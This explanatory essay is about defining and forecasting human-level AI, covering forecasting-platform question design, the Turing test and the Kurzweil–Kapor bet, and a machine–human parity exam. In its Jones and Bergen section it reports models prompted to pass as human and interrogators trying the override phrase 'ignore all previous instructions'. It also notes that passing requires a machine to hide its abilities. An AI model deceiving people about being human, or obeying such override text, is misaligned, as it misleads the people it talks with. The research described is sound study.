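# Defining and measuring human-level AI and whole brain emulation as forecasting milestones

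## From an idea to a question that can be resolved

Human-level artificial intelligence is, roughly, AI that can do the mental work people do. Whole brain emulation (WBE) is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain from a scan of its structure. Forecasters treat both as milestones and try to predict when they will be reached. They use these predictions to build AI timelines, which are probability distributions over the date at which AI reaches some stated level. Published dates for human-level AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they often define human-level AI differently.

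Operationalisation means replacing a vague idea with conditions that people can observe. Someone in 2041 who knew everything machines could do might still be unable to tell whether the forecast "human-level AI by 2040" had come true. The forecast doesn't specify which tasks count, whether the machine must match an average adult, a working professional or the best specialist in each field, or who runs the test and who rules on the result.

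Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting accuracy, tests an operationalisation by asking whether a clairvoyant could look ahead and say definitively whether the question's conditions were met. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, recommends this test to question writers. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* say that a question about whether an AI will exhibit a goal its creators did not supply would have difficulty passing. A clairvoyant could see everything the AI did and still not know how to tell one AI goal from another. The guidelines suggest asking several narrower questions that together address the theme.

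### The parts of a question and its life

A forecasting question needs an event, resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide whether and when the question has an answer), a source or judge, a deadline, and a fallback for when the source or judge fails. For example, the 2040 claim could become "Before January 1, 2040, will a laboratory publish results in which a single AI system scores at least as well as the median of 50 working professionals on each of 20 named tests, under the same time limits?" Three named academics would settle disputes. If nobody had run the tests by the deadline, the answer would be No.

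The 50 professionals and their time limits are the human baseline, meaning the people the machine is compared with and the conditions they work under. Replacing them with 50 prizewinners would move the expected date by years, though the headline would stay the same. The fallback matters as much. Under this one, the question resolves No if no laboratory runs the tests, even if a machine could pass all of them in 2035, so the forecast is partly about whether laboratories will run them.

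Metaculus moderators use an approval checklist to catch small errors in questions. Dates should be absolute, because a reader ten years later may not know when "the next 100 years" began. The headline should match the resolution criteria. If an author names a data source, the moderator checks whether the author cares about that source's verdict or about the true answer, and asks for a backup source if it's the true answer. Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the topic is important enough. A serious test of human-level AI takes far longer, so authors have a reason to rely on somebody else's published result.

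Once a question opens, users can make and revise forecasts until it closes. The resolution date is when the question's author expects the answer to be known, and is often just a guess, according to the Metaculus FAQ. One example is RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024), about a site for programming competitions. It opened on January 1, 2024, drew 489 forecasters and closed on December 31. It resolved No five days later, with the community forecast at about 1 percent.

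Metaculus strongly discourages editing a question after it opens, because a change can alter the meaning of forecasts people have already made. It has still edited the criteria of its long-running questions on general AI.

Only administrators can resolve a public question on Metaculus, and in competitions Metaculus has sole discretion over the final decision. A yes-or-no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Ambiguous means the facts are too unclear to settle the question. A question about the price of ransomware kits resolved this way after Microsoft stopped publishing the figure in its yearly report, as did a question about the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest. Annulled means the facts are clear but the question itself is not. Metaculus introduced Annulled in April 2023 and had used Ambiguous for both cases until then. Forecasters get no score in either case.

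### Reading a date forecast

Most milestones in this field are posed as "when" questions, which forecasters answer with a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a community prediction, based on the median and with more weight on recent forecasts. The community median is the date with half of the combined probability before it and half after.

A single year is a poor summary of a forecast whose distribution is wide and lopsided. One example is Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021), which is about AI making better forecasts than people on Metaculus itself. In March 2025 the question had 172 forecasters and a median of 2031. The community gave a one-in-four chance to 2026 or earlier (the lower quartile) and another one-in-four chance to dates after 2043 (the upper quartile), including 2 percent beyond the question's upper bound.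 The median was five years after the lower quartile but twelve years before the upper quartile.

The probability beyond the upper bound covers both "much later" and "never." If the bound passes without the event, the question resolves as later than the bound. For example, a Metaculus question on the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as "> March 29, 2022." Because the probability beyond the bound has no dates attached, the average date is undefined unless someone assumes dates for it. The median can still be calculated as long as less than half of the probability lies beyond the bound.

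### Who forecasts and who decides

Metaculus users state probabilities and build up a scored record rather than trading in a market. Any user may propose a question, but moderators select and edit the proposals.

Manifold is a play-money market where people buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the probability. The person who creates a market normally also resolves it. Manifold's guidance on when others may step in lists preserving the creator's autonomy as an aim, alongside quick resolution and clearer criteria. Letting creators resolve their own markets makes it easy to ask vague questions, but it also means that traders are partly forecasting what the creator will decide.

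In an expert survey, researchers answer once and nobody resolves the questions or scores the answers, so the organisers can use a definition that no administrator could apply. Panels fall somewhere between surveys and forecasting questions that are resolved and scored. A chosen group, often of superforecasters (people with a strong record on shorter-range questions), discusses a question and gives probabilities.

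Analysts often put these results in one table. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which discusses a tournament of superforecasters and experts, includes three surveys from 2017 to 2019 whose dates for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence range from 2060 to 2068. An important caveat in the notes beside the figures is that human-level machine intelligence requires machines to outperform people at all tasks, whereas "transformative AI", another common milestone, could arrive with systems that only complement people at some of them.

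People disagree about how much to write down in advance. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a discussion of how to resolve forecasts, describes a choice between front-loading the work, by writing detailed rules at the start, and back-loading it, by stating principles and a procedure for deciding later. Detailed rules protect forecasters from a judge's whims, but they also lock in the question writer's assumptions about the future, which is a real drawback for a question about AI in 2040.

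### How technical questions fail

The most obvious failure is ambiguity, where a key word has several reasonable meanings. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it. Metaculus had the same problem with a question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", a term whose definition varies with the researcher, the fusion method and what counts as energy in and out.

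A question is underspecified when its rules don't cover something that happens, even though their wording may be clear. Metaculus users forecast whether Russia would order a general mobilisation by January 1, 2023. Russia ordered a partial one, which the criteria did not adequately cover. Questions about AI often fail to provide for uneven ability. Suppose the criterion is that software transcribes speech better than people do, and a study finds that it does so in business meetings but not in noisy kitchens. The criterion doesn't cover this mixed result.

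Some questions resolve cleanly but fail to measure what they were meant to measure. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls these questions "misaligned" because their letter diverges from their spirit. For example, a program could meet a carelessly written criterion by passing a medical exam whose answers were in its training data, which would reveal little about its medical ability. A contributor to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes traders on Kalshi, a real-money market, losing large sums on a debt market that in his view had plainly failed to serve its purpose. He adds that it is also not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve against the common-sense answer on what most people would call a technicality.

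A milder version of this failure involves no trick. If only one laboratory could enter a contest, a forecast of when AI will win it is mostly a forecast of that laboratory's plans. A badly placed threshold can also make the answer depend on one unusual case, as when a question about automating "all jobs" stays unresolved because nobody bothers to automate one craft.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8 percent. It estimates a rate of about 4 percent for questions written by its own AI system, but this is based on 3 bad questions in a checked sample of 100, with an interval of 1.1 to 8.4 percent, so the system may not be better than Metaculus. The system's questions also resolved within about three months. Metaculus warns that good questions are harder to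 write when they concern the more distant future, and the 8 percent rate across all topics probably understates the rate for questions about human-level AI.

### The question about AI forecasters

By June 2026 Metaculus had annulled the question with the 2031 median. *When will an AI program be better than humans* ended with 185 forecasters and a last community median of August 2032. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, one man in Texas built the winning system and estimated that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

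Metaculus gives no reason next to the result, and no public explanation has been found. Its general rules suggest that the question was defective, because annulment is for cases where what happened is clear. Two defects seem likely, though this is conjecture: the word "humans", and the measure the question used, since Metaculus has changed its scoring system since the question was written in April 2021.

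"Humans" can mean very different opponents. The Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions run for only about four months. Metaculus also pits bots against "Pros", its own top forecasters, and *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the Pros were still ahead of every individual bot in May 2026. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, also reported by the Hindustan Times, suggested parity with superforecasters on a different set of questions. The community prediction is even harder to beat, since Metaculus says it is often better than any individual. As of September 2026, the claim that AI forecasts better than humans was true for nearly everyone in the Cup, doubtful for professionals, and untested on questions that take years to resolve.

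Narrower wordings produce earlier forecasts. In January 2025, the median forecast for "When Will an AI be Amongst the Best Forecasters on Metaculus" (Metaculus, 2024) was July 2027, with 2.4 percent of the probability beyond the upper bound of January 2, 2034. This is weak evidence because only 14 people had forecast, but the median was about four years earlier than the March 2025 median on the broader question.

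Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* compares AI with a specific opponent and, if no decisive evidence appears, falls back on the market creator's own degree of belief. The creator promised not to trade in the market. Such a fallback nearly guarantees an answer, but everyone who uses the answer has to trust one person's judgement.

### When the score may never arrive

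The annulled question was due to close on December 31, 2299. Metaculus scores forecasts when a question resolves, so a forecaster who put most of the probability in the 2100s could not have expected to live long enough to be rewarded for being right.

Suppose the future is divided into periods, and a forecaster believes the event will fall in period $i$ with probability $f_i$ and reports $g_i$. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability reported for the outcome that occurs. The expected score is then $\sum f_i \log g_i$, which is highest when the forecaster reports honestly, with $g_i = f_i$. If the forecaster gives weight $w_i$ to a score received when outcome $i$ occurs, the sum to maximise becomes $\sum f_i w_i \log g_i$, and the incentive is to report probabilities proportional to $f_i w_i$.

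Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2040, but cares only a fifth as much about a score received after 2040 as about one received earlier. Their best strategy is to report an 83 percent chance that it arrives before 2040. Impatience and the chance of dying first can therefore make forecasts too early.

Forecasters have the opposite incentive, to report a lower probability than they believe, when some outcomes would leave nobody to resolve the question. For example, a forecaster might believe there is a 40 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035, and that in a quarter of those cases a catastrophe would destroy the platform or its users. Forecasts would never be scored in those cases, so reporting 33 percent would give the best expected score. In the extreme case, a question on whether the world will end by some date, the best strategy is always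 to give the lowest probability allowed.

Nobody knows how much real forecasters distort their answers in this way. Most Metaculus questions carry no prize, and the platform says its users are often motivated by altruism, so many may report what they believe. Survey respondents face neither distortion, but they also have no score that rewards careful answers.

The same arithmetic applies to much nearer questions when one of the answers has no route to resolution. Early in 2022, Metaculus had a question open on whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv that year. Reports from February were too unclear to establish whether this had already happened. If the question had stayed open, it could only have resolved as Yes or Ambiguous. Ambiguous results aren't scored, so forecasters would have done best by confidently predicting Yes, whatever they believed. Metaculus resolved the question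 as Ambiguous. It now annuls any question that lacks a clear path to both Yes and No, even if the event has clearly occurred.

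## The Turing test as a dated bet

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

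Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He specified the length of the test, the kind of interrogator and the error rate, but not who would run the games or how many they would need.

Turing meant the 70 percent as a prediction of progress, but contest organisers later turned it into a pass mark of fooling 30 percent of the judges in five minutes. In 2014 a chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reached that mark while posing as a child who spoke imperfect English. *No, the Turing test has not been passed* (2014) objected that the program used the same tricks as ELIZA, a rules-based chatbot from the 1960s. It picked up keywords, repeated the judge's statements with small substitutions and fell back on vague replies. Anyone slightly familiar with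 chatbots could have quickly recognised it as one.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on a much harder test. Kapor's claim is that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, and only a test it arranges can settle it, according to a clarification on the Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

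Kurzweil set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) after consulting Kapor. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve or name a substitute, and those two members choose the third. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils (the people the computer competes against), and the judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

In each trial, every judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, which takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. A full session has at least three trials, so it involves at least 72 hours of interviews. The foils are told to respond in as human a way as possible, and neither they nor the computer has to tell the truth about themselves.

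At least two of the three judges must label the computer human. The judges rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must also equal or exceed that of at least two foils. For example, if the judges rank the computer 1, 3 and 3, its median is 3, so at least two foils must have medians of 3 or lower.

With so few judges, luck plays a large part. Suppose the computer imitates humans perfectly, so that each judge ranks the candidates effectively at random, and each judge labels the lowest-ranked candidate the machine. The computer would pass a single trial only about 56 percent of the time. The general rules don't specify how many of the three trials it must pass. The perfect imitator would succeed about 18 percent of the time if the committee required all three, and about 92 percent of the time if it required at least one. The committee's choice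 could therefore decide the bet.

Another rule that has aged badly bars judges and foils who have enhanced their intelligence with machine intelligence, including by using an external computer. By 2029, a strict reading could exclude anyone who works with an AI assistant. The two men may have to amend the rules, which they can do if they find them infeasible, unfair, inconsistent or contrary to Turing's intent.

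*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) presents both bettors' arguments. Kapor's case rests on experience. People have bodies, senses and emotions, and most of what they learn from living with them is tacit, so nobody has written it down. A computer that learned from books would lack this knowledge, and a smart judge could expose the computer by asking about things only a human would have lived through. Kapor thought a machine was more likely to win at *Jeopardy!* or get a perfect score on a college entrance exam than to pass the Turing test, because those tasks rely on recalling facts.

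Kurzweil argued that written language can express the whole of human thought, so a competent judge can test any part of it through typed conversation. In his view, no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would let a machine pass a properly designed test. He estimated the brain's capacity at about 20 million billion operations per second and expected ordinary silicon chips to match it before 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and the finished machine to then educate itself by reading.

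Large language models, which learned mainly from text and needed no brain scans, have since come closest to passing. Kurzweil was wrong about the route, at least so far, but these models are also a direct test of Kapor's claim about what text leaves out.

### Loebner silver and Barnett's question

The Loebner Prize began in 1991. Its organisers gave a bronze medal to the best program each year and reserved a silver medal for one that fooled half the judges. Stern (2005), in *It's That Time of Year Again*, put the silver prize at $25,000 and believed that no entrant had yet won more than bronze.

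According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, the 2018 Loebner Prize final had four judges, four programs and four humans. In each of four rounds, a judge had 25 minutes to question one program and one human. That is far less time than the Kurzweil–Kapor rules provide, but five times the five minutes in Turing's forecast.

The format kept changing, though. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* reports that the organisers of the first contest limited the topic and tenor of the conversations to give the programs a chance. The 2008 final used Turing's five-minute limit, according to *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*. A forecaster who reads that an AI must pass a test "equivalent to Loebner silver" therefore needs to know which year's contest the question writer meant.

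Matthew Barnett's question for Metaculus, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), sets a stricter standard. The conversation must last at least two consecutive hours, and judges and foils must all have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. The test must also be adversarial, meaning that the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the foils do their best to show that they are human. The question resolves on the date of a credible document reporting a pass, if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.

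The pass mark in Barnett's test is fairly lenient, and the difficulty comes from who takes part. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20 percent of the foils. With five foils, the AI has to beat only one, so a perfect imitator would have a five-in-six chance of satisfying any given judge. Its odds under Kurzweil's ranking rule are much worse.

In October 2025, the Metaculus community median, from 175 forecasters, was May 10, 2029, with half of the probability between November 2026 and October 2033. The median had been December 4, 2028 in February, so the predicted date was pushed back by about five months while language models were improving quickly.

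Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, also asked Metaculus forecasters about the bet, and the community forecast in October 2025 was 85 percent. The median of May 2029 on the stricter question implies a probability only somewhat above 50 percent for the same deadline. Both tests last two hours per interview. The difference may reflect the expert judges and foils, but it may also arise because the Long Now Foundation has undertaken to hold a final session in 2029, whereas nobody has to hold the stricter test.

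### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The best evidence so far comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The two cognitive scientists ran Turing's game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They released the first results in 2025 and published a version with a longer test in May 2026. They preregistered the work, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

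The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. This produced 1,023 usable games with a median of eight messages each.

The test is harder for a machine when the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. In earlier two-party experiments, where the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human, people judged GPT-4o human 77 percent of the time. Those interrogators could compare the witness only with their own idea of how people talk. In the three-party test, the interrogator also talks to a real person and knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine.

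Jones and Bergen gave some models a "persona" prompt that told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The other prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background facts, but didn't give it a character to play. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human, in percent.

| Machine and prompt | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
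|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

A machine passed if interrogators picked it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50 percent, the rate that guessing would produce. This criterion is weak because it's easier to meet in a small study. GPT-4.5 without a persona passed with the Prolific group, which picked it in 42 percent of 76 games, and failed with the undergraduates. Bored participants guessing at random would also produce a pass, which is why Jones and Bergen included ELIZA. Interrogators reliably identified it as a machine, so they were paying some attention. With the persona, GPT-4.5 exceeded the criterion,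 and both groups picked it significantly more often than the real person.

The persona prompt doesn't undermine the result much, since every program needs instructions of some kind and a model without any would identify itself as an AI. But people supplied part of the skill by writing the prompt. The models could play a convincing human when given a description of one, but were much worse at working out for themselves what would convince people.

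### What makes a test hard

Jones and Bergen added the 15-minute test to answer the complaint that five minutes is too short. They recruited 205 new Prolific participants and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Both language models passed again, though the extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. LLaMa, the only model tested both times with the same prompt and the same kind of participant, fell from 65 to 56 percent. That drop could be chance, but interrogators in the five-minute study also did better against LLaMa in longer games. The Kurzweil–Kapor interviews last two hours, eight times as long as the longest of these chats, and a persona that holds up for 22 messages might contradict itself in that time.

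Skilled judges would probably make a bigger difference. Most interrogators made small talk. The few who typed something bizarre, or tried a jailbreak such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were right most often, and an expert would try both. However, interrogators who reported knowing more about language models were no more accurate than the rest, though self-reported knowledge is a poor substitute for practice at exposing chatbots. Jones and Bergen list tests with recruited experts as future work.

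Questions about human experience, the kind Kapor preferred, were among the least effective at telling models from people. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models' training text is full of people describing love or the wind on their faces. Enough of this tacit knowledge seems to have been written down for models to handle such questions, at least in short chats.

The foils also affect the result, because judges compare the machine with them. Brian Christian, a writer who served as a foil in the Loebner Prize, filled his replies with personal details and focused as much on style as on content. He wrote in Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* that no judge mistook him for a computer. Jones and Bergen's participants had no special incentive to do the same. A foil who gives dull answers, or pretends to be a bot for fun, makes it easy for the machine to win. Barnett's rules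 guard against this by instructing foils to try to make the AI lose.

Finally, a test needs enough trials to separate skill from luck. Suppose a program has a 23 percent chance of fooling each judge, which was ELIZA's rate in the five-minute games. With four judges, it would have about a 23 percent chance of fooling at least two and winning Loebner silver. A program that fooled each judge half the time would miss the medal in about 31 percent of contests. The main advantage of Jones and Bergen's study over the more demanding tests is that it included hundreds of games, while those tests are planned with a handful of judges.

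### What the result settles

Turing's forecast has come true, about 25 years late. Interrogators correctly identified the human in only 27 percent of games against GPT-4.5 with a persona and 64 percent without one, both below the 70 percent limit in his forecast.

The result doesn't meet the Kurzweil–Kapor or the Barnett standard. The interviews were too short, the judges were not experts, and the Long Now Foundation did not arrange the test. Kurzweil himself did not accept Goostman as a pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and expected a long period of dubious claims.

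Loebner silver is the closest case. GPT-4.5 fooled well over half the interrogators, which would have been a strong claim to the medal under the five-minute format of 2008. The 2018 format allowed 25 minutes, and the May 2023 post describes its judges as experts. GPT-5's 59 percent came after 15 minutes with ordinary participants, so a pass is plausible but not established.

Nobody can settle the matter by entering the Loebner Prize, because its organisers discontinued it after the 2019 contest, which had no judges. Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* two years later, in 2021. Five forecasters gave a median of July 2031, and the question resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025.

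A much more popular Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, was about the standard rather than the medal. It had 791 forecasters and a community forecast of 60 percent. In December 2024 it had closed and was awaiting resolution, and it is unclear whether Metaculus has resolved it since. Metaculus still uses the silver standard as one item in a longer list of criteria for general AI, so the same difficulty could delay that question too.

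Traders have raised this problem on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on when an AI will be able to pass a high-quality adversarial test. One asked when the tests would take place, and another replied that there probably weren't any planned. The market is about the year in which a capable system exists, so it could in principle resolve without a test, but then somebody would have to judge whether an untested system would have passed.

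### Imitation and ability

Critics often object that the Turing test measures imitation rather than intelligence. Turing anticipated part of this objection. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise think well in its own way but fail to pass for a man. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. We can therefore learn more from a pass than from a failure. If Kapor wins in 2029, the machine may have failed because it knew too much or because its developers had trained it not to lie.

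To avoid failing in this way, a machine has to hide its strengths. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the candidate takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. Jones and Bergen found in practice that a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable signs that it was human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness."

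The objection also applies to machines that pass. Only 12 percent of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, so a model could win most of them without showing much of either. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over real people 73 percent of the time because it fit their idea of a human better than the real people did. That idea will change as people get used to talking to machines.

Defenders reply that an expert adversarial test leaves much less room for this. A judge can move from chess to grief to a news story, and the May 2023 post on the Loebner Prize points out that the judge can aim every question at any weakness a program has. Two hours of such questioning would probably expose a system that only had a convincing style. Kurzweil and Kapor agree on this, since both assume a competent judge and disagree only about whether a machine could pass the test.

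The reply is persuasive about tricks, but it overstates what a judge can learn. Candidates may decline a question. Turing's candidate, asked for a sonnet, replies, "Count me out on this one." That answer is suspicious only if the human foils would have written the sonnet. Nor can a judge penalize a candidate for failing to prove a theorem that none of the foils could prove. The test therefore measures ability only up to the level of the foils, and a committee testing for expert ability would have to recruit foils who are experts in every field the judges might raise.

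## The human-machine intelligence parity exam

A machine can fail a Turing test by being too good at arithmetic. An exam avoids this problem because the machine only has to earn marks, not seem human. In *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, the Metaculus user Anthony (2016) asked forecasters about a two-hour exam in which a machine competes against three graduate students.

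### How the exam works

The three students study physics, mathematics and computer science, one each, at universities in the top 25 of a recognised list. Three expert interviewers, who have no say in which students take part, send the same questions to all four candidates. The interviewers can use text, images, speech or any other electronic means. A disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing who gave them. Manifold's market *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* uses the same rules with an earlier deadline, and adds that the interviewers may think of new questions during the exam.

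The interviewers must design the questions to favour the humans. This makes the exam adversarial, like the harder conversation tests, but the interviewers look for tasks the machine does badly, not for signs that it is a machine. Instead of textbook problems, they could ask candidates to read a cluttered diagram or learn the rules of an invented game. If they notice the machine struggling with diagrams, they can give every candidate more of them.

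All four candidates have full access to the internet but can't consult other people. The rules assume that the machine itself isn't available online, so the students can't copy its answers, but they don't exclude other AI systems. As written, they would let a student in 2026 paste every question into a chatbot, and the machine would have to outscore people using systems almost as good as itself. Manifold's market creator edited that market's rules to ban consulting other AI systems. Search engines that use AI in the background are still allowed, but the administrator should try to hide AI-written answers at the top of the results. Without a similar rule, the Metaculus exam gets harder for the machine to pass whenever public chatbots improve.

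The rules as Manifold quotes them contain no pass mark, and we could not determine the pass mark in the Metaculus original. The calculations below assume that the machine must outscore at least two of the three students, which is the most likely rule.

### Luck and repeated sittings

If the four candidates are equally able, every ranking is equally likely, and the machine has a 50 percent chance of passing by coming first or second. The chance would be 25 percent if it had to beat all three students and 75 percent if it had to beat only one.

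The quoted rules also don't limit the number of sittings. A weaker machine with a 20 percent chance of passing each sitting would have about a 67 percent chance of passing at least one of five ($1 - 0.8^5$). A machine equal to the students would have about a 97 percent chance.

These figures depend on the sittings being independent. If the machine fails because it can't read diagrams, and every team of interviewers discovers this, more sittings won't help it much. But a question about whether any machine passes before a deadline resolves Yes at the first pass, regardless of any failures, so it can resolve Yes for a system that most panels of students would beat. Requiring three passes in five sittings would cut the weaker machine's chance to about 6 percent and leave the equal machine's at 50 percent. This would test parity better but require five times as many students.

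### Why a near-certain question stays open

In October 2024, the 1,386 forecasters on Anthony's question had a median forecast of 97.5 percent, which Metaculus displayed as 98, and a mean of 83.2 percent. If the two figures weight forecasters in the same way, the less confident half averaged between 66 and 69 percent, well below the median.

By November 2025 the community forecast had fallen to 96 percent, with about 2,800 forecasters. The drop was small in percentage points, but it lowered the odds from 39 to 1 to about 24 to 1 in a year when models were improving quickly. Forecasters may have become more worried that nobody would run the exam, or the new forecasters may have been more cautious.

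Taken literally, the question resolves Yes only if a machine becomes good enough to pass and somebody examines it properly before 2040. The probability of both can't be higher than the probability of either one, so anyone who forecasts 96 percent must be at least 96 percent confident that the exam will take place, or expect Metaculus to accept something close to it.

There is a reasonable case for that confidence. The exam needs only seven people and an afternoon, whereas a single trial in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet takes 24 hours of interviews, and there are many years left to hold it. But no organisation has to hold it. AI companies have little reason to pay for questions designed to make their products fail, and an academic gains little by confirming what nearly everyone expects. In September 2025, Barnett's question about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet stood at 85 percent and the parity question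 at 96 percent, even though the bet has a committed organiser. The parity question runs ten years longer, which probably explains most of the difference, but its forecasters don't seem to have lowered their estimates much to account for the lack of an organiser.

### The Manifold copy

The Manifold market resolves Yes if a machine passes the exam before 2030. It resolves No if someone gives the exam to a state-of-the-art system in 2029 and it fails. If neither happens, the market resolves to its creator's credence that an existing system could pass. If that credence were 80 percent, each Yes share would pay 80 percent of the full amount. The creator has promised not to trade in the market.

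This fallback, like the one in Manifold's market on AI forecasters, can determine most of the price. Suppose traders think there is a 10 percent chance that somebody runs the exam, and a 95 percent chance that the machine passes if the exam is run. A price of 74 percent then implies that traders expect the creator's credence to average about 72 percent if nobody runs it. The creator's future opinion accounts for about 65 of the 74 percentage points.

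Under the rules, holding the exam could also hurt the Yes side. If the best machine in 2029 is exactly as able as the students, it has a 50 percent chance of passing a single exam. If no exam is held, the market's creator might be almost certain that the machine could pass, and so resolve the market close to 100 percent.

The Manifold market's price was 74 percent in both April 2025 and May 2026. It had 32 traders on both dates and about the same total volume, 1,825 units of play money, so apparently almost nobody had traded in between. The price is therefore better treated as an old forecast than as evidence that opinion held steady for a year.

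### Forecasts that borrow the exam

Other questions define human-level AI by the parity exam, so they have the same problems. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) is about whether world output will rise by at least 30 percent in any of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. The community forecast was 67 percent in February 2022 and 58 percent in June 2025.

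*Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2022 Metaculus contest essay, judged the exam criteria "fairly strict" and treated them as consistent with a stronger Metaculus definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence). Forecasters gave AGI under that definition a 75 percent chance of arriving by 2090. The essay multiplied this by the 67 percent to get roughly a 50 percent chance of 30 percent growth by 2105.

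The multiplication depends on the two definitions describing similar machines, which is doubtful. The stronger definition includes assembling physical objects, but a machine can pass the parity exam without moving anything. The exam also sets no limit on running costs, so the first machine to pass might be too expensive to replace many workers. The 15 years start when a machine is shown to have reached human level, so if capable machines transformed the economy in the early 2030s but nobody examined one until 2039, the boom could come too early to count.

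Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?* puts the chance of US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050 at 30 percent if parity arrives by 2040 and 15 percent if it doesn't. Read literally, the criteria count parity as not having arrived even if machines could have passed the exam but nobody gave it to them.

Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* copies a question that uses the parity forecast to detect sudden progress. A surprise means that the odds at least triple within two months, in both the community forecast and Metaculus' separately calculated prediction. If the community forecast starts at 96 percent, tripling the odds would only raise it to about 98.6 percent. An announcement that a university had scheduled the exam could cause that increase without any advance in AI.

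### Parity with whom?

The surprise question describes the exam as a comparison with "human experts" in the three subjects. Graduate students at leading universities know far more about their subjects than most adults, but they are still learning to do research. Matching a typical adult, a graduate student or a leading physicist would be three different milestones, which AI could reach at different dates.

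The students are also specialists, which makes them easier to beat on a mixed exam. Rein, Hou, Stickland and colleagues wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry for *GPQA* (2023). People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 percent right. Skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, even with web access and over half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25 percent. If the parity exam weighted its three subjects equally and the students did as well as those groups, each student would average about 44 percent. A machine that scored 50 percent in every subject would beat all three students overall but do worse than each in their own field.

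In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. To reach a level as a general system, an AI must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. The paper rated ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as Emerging.

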